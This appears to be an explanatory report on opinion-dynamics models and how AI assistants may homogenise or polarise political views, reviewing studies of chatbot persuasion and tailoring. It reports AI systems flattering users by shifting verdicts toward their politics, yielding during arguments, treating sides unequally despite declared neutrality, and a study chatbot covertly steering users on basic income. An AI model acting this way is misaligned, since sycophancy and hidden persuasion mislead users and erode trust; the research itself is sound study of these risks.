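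Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, proved a general version of this result. They were studying inquiry, so their constant signal is the truth about some question, and the people who give it weight are truth seekers. Their Funnel theorem states that, under fairly weak conditions on how people influence each other, everyone ends up at the truth if everyone gives it some weight, however small. Douven and Hegselmann (2021), in *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model*, illustrate this with 50 simulated people and a signal at 0.7. The weight on the signal was only 0.1, and the bound was 0.05, which would otherwise leave the population in many small clusters. Nearly everyone was close to 0.7 within 25 rounds.

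The algebra is the same whether the signal is true or false, so a source fixed at a false value would draw people together in the same way.

Kurz and Rambau proved that even if some people ignore the source, those who keep giving it at least some minimum weight eventually reach its position. Those who ignore it may follow, because they listen to people who listen to the source, or they may never reach it if nobody under its influence has an opinion close enough to theirs. Hegselmann and Krause's "Leading the pack" theorem covers the most favourable case, in which a single truth seeker leads everyone else to the truth.

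Opinions can also move toward the source irregularly. In an example adapted from Kurz and Rambau, the source is at 0.2, a listener who gives it a weight of 0.2 starts at 0.4, another person who ignores it is at 0.02, and ε = 0.2. The listener moves steadily to 0.217 over eleven rounds. The other person is then within range, and the listener jumps past the source to 0.135 before both gradually approach 0.2. Kurz and Rambau conclude that the pull, the bound and the number of people are not enough to predict how long convergence will take.

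Glass and Glass (2021), in *Opinion Dynamics of Social Learning with a Conflicting Source*, compared a signal that truth seekers hear at any distance with one that they hear only within ε. They simulated 100 people, with the signal at 0.75, and averaged 200 runs for each setting. With ε below 0.2, raising the share of truth seekers from 5% to 90% brought the population much closer to the signal when truth seekers could hear it at any distance. When they could hear it only within ε, the same increase made almost no difference, and neither did a stronger pull toward the signal. At ε = 0.2 the population typically split in two, with truth seekers in both groups.

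### Why a stronger source can win fewer people

When people listen to the source only if it is within ε of their own opinion, or when some people ignore it, a stronger source can attract fewer followers. For example, suppose one person is at 0.5, another is at 0.75, the source is at 1, and ε = 0.3. The person at 0.75 hears both the source and the other person. The person at 0.5 cannot hear the source, so the source can influence that person only through the one at 0.75.

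This version of the model includes the source in the Hegselmann-Krause average. A weak source counts as one person and a strong one as ten.

| Round | Weak source: far person | Weak source: near person | Strong source: far person | Strong source: near person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.792 | 0.625 | 0.994 |
| 3 | 0.740 | 0.826 | 0.625 | 0.999 |
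| 4 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.625 | 1.000 |

With the weak source, the near person stays at 0.75 in the first round because the source and the far person pull equally in opposite directions. The far person moves up to 0.625. Both keep rising, and by round 3 the far person is within 0.3 of the source and hears it directly. From then on they move together and eventually reach 1. With the strong source, the near person moves almost all the way to the source in one round. The far person again moves to 0.625, but the two are now 0.313 apart and no longer influence each other. The source gains one follower instead of two, and the two people end up 0.375 apart, further than the 0.25 they started with.

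Hegselmann (2014), in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, found this pattern in simulations of 50 ordinary people and a group of radicals who all held the opinion 0.9 and listened to nobody. He varied the number of radicals from 1 to 50 and the ordinary people's confidence bound from 0.01 to 0.5. The same equations can represent a charismatic leader as a single radical whose opinion is counted many times. *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders, and other constant signals* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2015) covers all such fixed influences with a single model.

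In one range of bounds, adding radicals slightly but clearly reduced the number of people who ended up at 0.9. In another range, the outcome changed abruptly with the number of radicals. A few won over nobody, somewhat more won over everyone, and still more won over fewer people. Hegselmann also tried a variant in which people average their bounds as well as their opinions. Radicals have a bound of zero, so contact with them made ordinary people less willing to listen to others. The whole population then became radical only if it had started with a much wider bound.

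Hegselmann ran each combination only once, always from the same evenly spaced opinions, and warned that such a regular start might hide the effect of opinions crowding together by chance. Pineda and Buendía's simulations help address this because they used random starts. Their population had 1,000 members, half with one bound and half with another. At each step a random person met either the medium or another person, and the medium's intensity was the probability of meeting the medium. With bounds of about 0.25 and 0.45, the medium won a majority less often at an intensity of 0.6 than at 0.1. Pineda and Buendía's explanation is that people near the medium joined it too quickly to influence anyone else, and the population broke up early. With small bounds, convergence was slower and more intensity still brought more followers. In their version of the Hegselmann-Krause model, a medium with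 an intensity of 0.6 rarely won a majority.

Glass and Glass call the two sides of this contrast a "take-along" effect and a "leaving-behind" effect, terms they credit to Hegselmann and Krause. They found that having many listeners ("truth seekers") can leave other people behind, just as a strong pull can. With the signal at 0.75 and the strongest possible pull, ε had to be at least about 0.3 for everyone to reach the signal when 10% of people were truth seekers, and about 0.38 when 90% were. The larger group of truth seekers moved off together and out of range of the rest.

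Stronger influence can also become less effective in models without this kind of confidence bound. Sîrbu and colleagues describe a model in which people hold one of three positions and a very strong external influence becomes less successful. Dartmouth's *Math Study Shows How Extreme Messaging Hurts Campaigns* (2021) reports a study of election campaigns in which aggressive messages can move supporters into extreme social circles, where those supporters have less influence on undecided voters.

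The finding is therefore fairly robust as a property of models, but it requires that some people cannot or will not hear the source directly and depend on others to pass on its influence. If everyone gives the source some weight, nobody can be left behind, and the Funnel theorem applies however strong the pull is. For AI assistants, the reversal is most plausible when part of the population never consults them on an issue or dismisses what they say. The reversal also takes several rounds of conversation to develop. Right after a single exposure, a stronger pull still moves every listener further.

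### When there is a rival source

People who consult an assistant also read newspapers and watch television. Zheng and Porter (2026), in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, studied a population with two opposed media outlets, at −M and M on a scale from −1 to 1. In a tenth of the steps, a person chooses an outlet and moves halfway to it, regardless of distance. The closer people are to one side, the more likely they are to choose that side's outlet. In the other steps, people influence each other under the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule.

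Their population always ended in one or two large clusters. With the outlets at −0.5 and 0.5, a single cluster formed when the bound exceeded roughly 0.5 on this longer scale, or 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If M was above 0.4, this cluster drifted to one side of the centre, even though the two opposed outlets were equally strong.

The drift begins by chance. Once the cluster is slightly to the right of centre, its members choose the right-hand outlet a little more often, which moves them further right, and so on. But both outlets, on average, draw people back toward the middle. For a cluster at position x, the average position of the outlets its members choose is M·tanh(5x/2), which is approximately 2.5Mx near the centre. If M is greater than 0.4, the outlets that people choose therefore lie further out than the people themselves, and the cluster moves outward. With M = 0.5, it settles about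 0.36 from the centre, on either side. The 0.4 threshold depends on how strongly people prefer the nearer outlet, which Zheng and Porter set by assumption, so it is not a value to look for in data. In some runs, a second cluster later formed on the opposite side.

Glass and Glass added a conflicting source to their model of truth seeking. Only truth seekers responded to the signal, at 0.75, while the conflicting source, at 0.25, influenced anyone whose opinion was within ε of it. In one run, half the people were truth seekers who gave the signal a weight of 0.2, the conflicting source counted as 50 people, and ε was 0.3. The truth seekers ended at about 0.42 and the others at about 0.33. No one fully adopted either source's position, yet the standard deviation of opinions fell to about 0.04. Two sources that disagree can therefore make opinions almost as uniform as one source can, if both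 influence most people.

Greater willingness to listen can also prevent agreement here. With a stronger signal and a weaker rival, everyone reached 0.75 when ε was 0.38. When ε was 0.39, the rival still influenced the people who were not truth seekers as they approached the signal, so they stopped at about 0.63. The truth seekers, who listened to them, stopped at about 0.71.

### How an assistant differs from a broadcaster

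Modellers built most of these sources with radio, television, newspapers or political leaders in mind. Zheng and Porter let everyone hear both outlets because mass media are everywhere. An assistant mostly gives its view of a public issue after someone asks, so its reach could be small, and the people who ask are not a random selection. If most questions come from undecided people near the middle, the result will be closer to the 2.4% in the earlier comparison of listeners. If people with firm views at both ends also ask and give weight to the answers, it could be closer to 36%. But someone who asks may be less sure of the answer than someone who happens to see a broadcast, and would then have a wider bound if ε is read as uncertainty, as Weisbuch and colleagues read it.

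A broadcaster also sends the same programme to its whole audience, whereas an assistant writes a separate answer for each user and can respond to that user's objections. It can therefore act as a constant source for one user but reflect another user's views back to them, depending on how their questions reveal those views. The models can't predict much about this without a measured value of s, which probably differs for each issue.

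An assistant may differ most from a newspaper in who trusts it. People can easily dismiss a newspaper known to lean toward the other side, and in Zheng and Porter's model they seldom choose the outlet opposed to their views. If people in opposing camps consult the same assistant and give its answers some weight, it can influence both camps even though they do not listen to each other. Cicolani, Ouahab and Pignotti (2024), in *Opinion dynamics under common influencer assumption or leadership control*, proved that opinions converge in Hegselmann-Krause-type models when people who do not interact directly share a common influencer, even if influence arrives with a delay. An assistant that both camps trust could be such an influencer. If each camp instead comes to prefer its own assistant, the case with two opposed outlets applies better, and the outcome depends on how often people still consult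 the one they like less.

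## Whether the assistant tells different users the same thing

How much a shared assistant narrows opinion depends on s, the amount by which it moves its answer toward each user's view. No single value of s fits every assistant and topic. In recent tests, assistants tailored their verdicts on contested issues a good deal and their statements about well-established facts very little, with large differences between assistants.

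Studies that seem to disagree about this have often measured different things. If two people ask an assistant whether their city should cap rents, its answers could differ in position (the verdict it gives), framing ("protecting tenants" for one person and "restricting owners" for the other), or selection of facts (the research it mentions). It may also give one person a verdict and decline to give the other any.

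Position is the easiest to measure. Researchers invent users who differ only in their views, send the same question from each, and score the answers on the opinion scale. The slope of the answers against the users' positions is an estimate of s. Researchers can test framing in a similar way by listing pairs of loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and checking whether the assistant's choice follows the user's.

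For selection of facts, researchers have to break answers into separate claims and count how often each appears. Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure from ecology, turns those counts into an effective number of claims:

D = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is claim i's share of the total. Four equally common claims give 4. If one claim accounts for 85% of the total and three others for 5% each, D is only 1.8. To compare two groups of users, one can divide D for their pooled answers by the average D within the groups (the geometric mean, with equal numbers of claims from each). The ratio is 1 if both groups hear the same claims in the same proportions, and 2 if they have no claims in common. If each group hears four equally common claims and three of those are the same, it is about 1.2.

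### A narrow selection of facts

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the range of claims in language models' answers, but did not vary the user's politics. They gave 27 models requests on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 templates from IssueBench, which is based on real users' questions. This produced 1.7 million answers containing about 70 million claims. For comparison, they extracted claims from up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic.

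Every model gave a narrower range than the search. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged an effective 2,621 claims per topic, against 3,110 for search. Search was therefore at least 18.7% more diverse, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less diverse than search. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the press release for the study, turns the first figure round and gives 18.7% less.)

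The range had also widened over three years of releases in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Google's Gemma 3 and in GPT-5. Models that could draw on retrieved web pages had a range of roughly 1,600 effective claims, compared with 940 for the same models working from memory. Larger models had a narrower range than smaller ones. The newest system in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed further since then.

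In comparing chatbots with search, Wright and colleagues measured the variety available to a whole population that asks in many different ways. Few people read 40 pages when they search, however. Someone who opens only the top two results may well meet fewer claims than someone who reads one chatbot answer, and if everyone opens the same two results, search is a common source too.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found the same narrowness on questions with many right answers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but in ten attempts the models produced only Euclid's. Asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, they named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. None of these answers is wrong, but a million students who each get Euclid's proof see less variety as a group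 than a million students with different teachers.

The people asking questions in both studies revealed nothing about themselves. The studies are good evidence that an anonymous user gets a repetitive selection, but they don't show whether the selection changes once the assistant has some information about the user's politics.

### How alike the assistants are

People who use different assistants still share a source, in effect, if the assistants agree with one another. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that Seth Wynes and two co-authors at the University of Waterloo found that chatbots tend to favor policies already in place. They wrote policy dilemmas in two versions. In one version, for example, a political staffer is considering a new rule that would stop wind turbines while birds migrate, losing 1% of the emissions savings. In the other, the rule is already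 in force and the staffer is considering repealing it. Across 28,800 responses from six chatbots, the advice favored the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation.

This matters for homogenisation because people in the same country live under the same policies, so a lean toward existing policies would push them all in one direction, whichever assistant they use. The dilemmas were artificial, though, and real policy questions seldom come with the trade-off clearly stated.

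A better-known claim of similarity rests on weaker evidence. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang, Yuanjun Chai and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and reexamined responses the original team had collected from 43 models. They found one dominant image, the river, and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the old ones, while weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the old ones.

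Agreement on the river metaphor is still high, but a more damaging criticism concerns how similarity was measured. *Artificial Hivemind* counted two answers as convergent if their textual similarity score exceeded 0.8, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally score close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained under this stricter test. But neither team collected human answers to the same prompts, so these data can't establish whether models' answers are more alike than people's. Agreement on a metaphor is also weak evidence of agreement on a subject like immigration.

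In a March 2026 Financial Times article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy preferences and political beliefs to test which way the main chatbots steer conversations. All of them nudged users away from the most extreme positions. xAI's Grok steered toward the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered toward the centre-left by similar amounts. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism.

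On this evidence, assistants take one of two positions, both well inside the range of public opinion. ChatGPT and Gemini, which together account for about four fifths of web traffic to AI assistants, take the same one. Burn-Murdoch reports that the chatbots' moderating effect remained after he accounted for their tendency to agree with users, and even when they knew a user's politics. This seems at first to conflict with the studies that find assistants tell people what they want to hear.

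### Verdicts that follow the user

Language models have agreed too readily with their users from early on. Researchers call this sycophancy. It arises partly because developers train models on ratings from people, who tend to prefer agreeable answers. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave 333 opinionated statements to five early chatbots, which agreed about three times as often as they disagreed.

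*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports the most informative recent test. In 7,500 conversations with six systems, a scripted user revealed a view on one topic through small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Only the user's views varied. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10, and Timoneda counted it as a refusal when a reply set out both sides without choosing one.

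The table gives the share of abortion answers that took no position, and how much the remaining answers differed between users at opposite ends of the range of views. The last column gives the same difference for a trivial question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

| System | Abortion: no position taken | Abortion: movement (points out of 10) | Pizza: movement (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
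| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | none | 7.6 |

Users' own views can be at most 10 points apart, so dividing the movement by 10 gives the lowest value of s consistent with it. That value is about 0.3 for GPT-5.5 on abortion and almost 0.9 for Grok on pizza, so a measured s applies only to one assistant and one topic. The figures for systems that mostly declined rest on few answers (65 for Claude), and Claude's movement did not hold up after accounting for its answering some kinds of user more than others.

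Every system changed its answers about pizza a great deal to suit the user, so the systems hold back on abortion because of how developers trained or instructed them, not because they can't read the user. On climate change and the wrongness of Nazism, which are questions with settled answers, five of the six systems kept the same position with every user. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

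A refusal to take a position is hard to place in an opinion model. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everybody else. Users who instead got a survey of both sides may have kept the opinions they had. They may also have concluded that the reasonable view lies somewhere in between, in which case a refusal acts as a source in the middle of the scale. The effect depends on the reader, so scoring the text cannot show which of these happened.

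Users who word the same question differently can get different answers, even if they don't state a view. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and scored stances on a five-point scale. Replacing one side's vocabulary with the other's in an otherwise identical question moved the stance by 0.74 points on average. Building one side's assumptions into the question moved it by 1.14. Changing only the vocabulary moved the model to the other side of the issue in 16.9% of cases for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for three closed commercial models.

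When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues described the user instead, stated ideology had by far the largest effect, while race, gender, age and education made little difference. The gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. If liberals and conservatives started at opposite ends of the scale, s would be between 0.15 and 0.37, and it would be larger if they started closer together. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) treats agreement with a user's identity and agreement with a user's stated opinion as separate tendencies, which seems right, since a model could easily have one without the other.

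### What happens during a longer conversation

These tests mostly cover a first answer or a few replies, and the assistant may give way further over a longer argument. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a language model play five political characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment leftist. The characters argued with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines, without ever naming their ideology. Each character ended the conversation with one codeword if it judged that it had won the chatbot over and another if it had given up. According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots converged toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

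That range probably overstates what ordinary users encounter. The characters were told to persuade, argued more coherently than most people do, and judged their own success. Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates a ceiling. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that the characters had drifted toward the chatbot's view, because in the great majority of conditions the characters held their original position in more than 85% of conversations.

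They also looked for the same behaviour in 7,674 real political conversations from WildChat, a public archive of chats with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored each side's vocabulary from −1 (liberal terms only) to 1 (conservative terms only), leaving out users who had asked for a particular slant. For each extra unit of slant in the user's wording, ChatGPT's wording moved by 0.32. When they compared conversations by the same person, it moved by 0.42. This measures framing and may reveal little about ChatGPT's position, because a reply that there is no evidence of illegal immigrants voting uses the user's term but rejects the user's claim.

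In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) tracked both real people and GPT-4o as they argued. They recruited 266 Americans and gave each person one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. One group read a fixed statement against their own view. The other two groups argued for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to oppose them. In one of these two groups, GPT-4o also had a profile of the participant, with demographic details, some general opinions and their written argument on the topic.

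| | Average change in the person (5-point scale) | Average change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

These are absolute changes, so some of the movement in the first column is just people giving a slightly different answer the second time. Neither chatbot group differed significantly from the group that read a fixed statement. The model's position moved much more than the participants' did, roughly halving the distance between them from about 3.5 points to 1.7. Both the participants and the model shifted more with personalisation, as Jiang and colleagues emphasise, but the increase for participants is well within random variation. Participants also thought the model had moved much less than it had.

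This chatbot started by opposing each user, so its starting position differed between users by design. The experiment therefore doesn't give a value of s for an ordinary assistant. It does suggest that an assistant's position can change considerably during a conversation, even when it is explicitly told which side to take.

Memory could carry such shifts from one conversation to the next. Assistants increasingly keep notes about their users, and a few remarks may be enough to infer a user's politics. In Timoneda's tests, every system correctly placed the user on a general scale from conservative to liberal after four statements about abortion. Grok then adapted its answers on gun control, which the user had not mentioned. Bisbee and colleagues found that the chatbots' language resembled the user's slightly more on topics that came up later in the session. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in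 *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested the effect of memory more directly. They put the views of two partisan characters and a neutral one into ChatGPT's memory and custom-instruction features to see how the inferred politics changed its responses beyond a single chat. If memory works as these results suggest, measurements on blank accounts will tend to understate s.

### How a tailored answer can still draw people together

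Burn-Murdoch's finding and the sycophancy results are consistent if tailoring is a matter of degree. When s is below 1, an answer lies between the user's view and the assistant's own position, so users on opposite sides of that position get different answers, but both answers pull them toward it.

On abortion, GPT-5.5 gave strongly conservative users answers that averaged 4.8 on Timoneda's scale, where 0 means illegal in all cases, and gave strongly liberal users answers that averaged 8.4. If those users themselves sit at 0 and 10, they are 10 points apart, but the answers they received are only 3.6 points apart. The difference between the answers looks like pandering, but each answer is also more moderate than the user who received it. If each user moves a tenth of the way toward the answer they read, the conservative ends up at about 0.5 and the liberal at about 9.8. The distance between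 them falls by 6.4%, compared with 10% if both had read the same answer.

So tailoring on this scale would remove about a third of the narrowing effect if people respond in the same way to views at any distance from their own. But if they ignore distant views, tailoring might add to the effect, because an answer at 4.8 is much closer to the conservative user than one at 7.5, the assistant's own position as inferred from the two averages.

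A chatbot can also adapt its position or framing to the user while giving the same facts. After the arguments about politics, Bisbee and colleagues asked the chatbots whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave the most conservative characters an outright "no" in roughly 60% to 70% of cases, compared with more than 85% for centrists and liberals. The softer replies typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" and then stated that investigations had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no to almost every character.

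Different users seem to get the same facts from an assistant's own statements, but much less so from the reading it suggests. Both chatbots matched news sources to the character's politics. When Grok recommended books by authors with a clear political leaning, those authors were conservative more than 90% of the time for the far-right character and less than 4% of the time for the far-left one. ChatGPT was less strict, and recommended Michelle Obama about equally to all five characters. Users who follow such suggestions would end up with different evidence even if the assistant itself told them all the same things.

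None of these studies has broken down the answers given to users with opposing views into individual claims and compared the two sets, so it is still partly conjecture that everyone hears the same considerations but a different verdict. Wright and colleagues' method of counting claims would combine easily with Timoneda's method of varying users.

### What developers' rules ask for

The large developers publish rules on political answers, and Timoneda summarises those in force in mid-2026. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". Anthropic has a similar document, called a constitution. In November 2025 it also published a test of political even-handedness that scores its own and competing models. xAI has said less about its method. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, a newsletter article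 on how Americans see bias in AI, Musk vowed to make Grok "politically neutral".

Whether models follow these rules depends on how the rules are read. GPT-5.5 clearly treats abortion as a topic on which it may take a position, since it did so in 93% of its answers. Its answers to users who had revealed nothing about themselves averaged 6.8, above the range of 4 to 6 that Timoneda had defined in advance as neutral. It moved to a strongly liberal position with liberal users, but only halfway toward conservative users. Claude avoided taking sides on abortion most of the time and on Catalan independence almost always. It treated both sides alike on independence, but on abortion it was far more likely to answer conservatives than liberals. Timoneda concludes that both companies declare neutrality and that both systems treat the two sides unequally, GPT much more so. The newer and smaller models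 that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested still adapted to the user's ideology, with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 doing so by similar amounts.

The developers' own tests would miss most differences in what a model tells different users. OpenAI writes about 500 prompts, each in five political slants, and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic asks for opposing positions on paired prompts and compares the results. Both tests vary the request but include nothing about the user, and both stop after one reply. A model could pass by writing equally good essays for and against rent control, yet in longer conversations tell tenants that it supports rent control and landlords that it opposes it. Timoneda notes that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's post on even-handedness covers how a system should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

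These tests also judge answers one at a time, so they are a poor guide to influence at scale. A grader would treat a slight lean as a slight fault, even if the model repeats it to hundreds of millions of people. Even-handedness would not prevent homogenisation, because an assistant that gave everyone the same balanced answer would still be an untailored source in the middle of the scale. Mirroring every user would protect the spread of opinion, but it would mean telling people whatever they already believe.

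Cen, who co-authored a study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections, has suggested a compromise between the two. The study found that users could steer the models' answers, and Cen told Fortune (2025) that it could be better to begin with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape what follows. Everyone would then start from the same answer, though the evidence from longer conversations suggests that many would not end with it.

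## How far users move, and whether distant users move less

A user who reads an assistant's answer may move much of the way toward it or not move at all. To predict the effect on a population, we need the pull a (the fraction of the gap between a user's view and the answer that one exposure closes) and the reach r (the share of people who hear the assistant on the issue). We also need the distance curve, which shows how the pull changes with the size of that gap, because a pull measured on people who half agree with an assistant may not hold for people who strongly disagree.

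### Rival predictions

If a source has a pull of 0.2 and two users are 0.3 and 0.6 away from it on a scale from 0 to 1, plain averaging moves them 0.06 and 0.12 toward it, in proportion to their distance. Under bounded confidence with ε = 0.4, the nearer user still moves by 0.06, but the further one doesn't move at all. Under the repulsion rule that Flache and colleagues use as an illustration, the nearer user moves 0.024 toward the source and the further one moves 0.024 away from it. Users might also all move by about the same amount, which would not fit any of these rules.

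The shape of the curve determines what happens to the spread. If Δ is how far a person moves, then

new variance = Var(x) + 2 Cov(x, Δ) + Var(Δ)

When the movements are small, the last term hardly matters, and the standard deviation changes by a fraction of about Cov(x, Δ)/Var(x). This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts people's movement from their starting opinions. Under plain averaging, the slope is −a. If everyone moves by the same amount, the slope is zero and the spread does not change, however large the mean shift. Researchers who measure opinions before and after a conversation could easily report this slope, but they usually report the average movement instead.

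### How much one exposure moves people

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues studied autocomplete suggestions in two experiments, which Dolan describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some saw AI suggestions of about 24 words, which the researchers had set to favour the tests. Their views ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. A static list of the same arguments had a weaker effect.

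The second experiment had 1,097 participants and four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier. Those who then used the tool moved toward its side, while the control group did not. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar shift among 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society.

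Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, concluded from the newer experiments that AI can homogenise people's thoughts as well as their words (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). But an average shift of half a point can't establish that, because everyone may have moved by the same amount.

Those writing tools had instructions to favour one side. Shu, Karell and colleagues also tested an AI without such instructions in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026). They had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968, then asked for their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of Wikipedia's summaries averaged 3.47, and readers of the default summaries by OpenAI's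 GPT-4o averaged 3.57. Readers of deliberately liberal summaries averaged 3.67, and readers of deliberately conservative ones averaged 3.36. All the summaries were factually accurate. Karell thought the effect probably depended on readers knowing little about the events, and told Dolan in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) that reading about the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no shift.

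Conversations designed to persuade have larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked for about nine minutes on average to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Their agreement with that position ended 9.4 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of 13.9 points with newer models, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters who argued for the same positions. The AI's advantage seemed to come from the amount of information it gave, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims and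 did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

To calculate the pull from these movements, we also need to know how far people were from the source, which researchers seldom measure. In the table, we assume that the average participant began in the middle of the scale and that the source was at one end. For the default history summaries, we instead use the Wikipedia readers' average as the starting point and place the summary at either 4 (somewhat liberal) or 5.

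| Exposure | Movement | Assumed gap | Implied pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased autocomplete, one essay | almost 0.5 points | 2 points | almost 0.25 |
| Default AI summaries, compared with Wikipedia | 0.10 points | 0.5 to 1.5 points | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| Persuasive conversation, 2025 study | 9.4 points | 50 points | 0.19 |
| Persuasive conversation, 2026 study | 13.9 points | 50 points | 0.28 |

A pull of about 0.2 is therefore a reasonable figure for a single session with an AI that is trying to persuade. The history summaries are closer to what people usually get from an assistant, but their pull is very uncertain because it depends on how liberal the text was.

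Much of the movement fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later, which would lower the pull to about 0.04.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, found that the effect faded more slowly, though they tracked it for a shorter time. They had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from fixed moral rules or from consequences. The two groups started out alike, but after the discussions they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination toward rules and 0.98 in their inclination toward consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. So two assistants with opposed positions can divide people who began with similar views.

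This fading is what we would expect if people remain attached to their first opinions, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All these participants read, wrote or talked about a topic that the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot with web search, file uploads and voice, much like commercial ones, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could import their preferences from the assistant they already used. They spent four weeks getting used to the new one, then the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

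For the 1,422 people in the stealth group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to do this whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, in one or two sentences and at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 did too, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money.

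After eight weeks, the stealth group had moved 0.034 standard deviations toward the side the chatbot argued for. That is about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

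One reason for the difference is that UBI seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered it.

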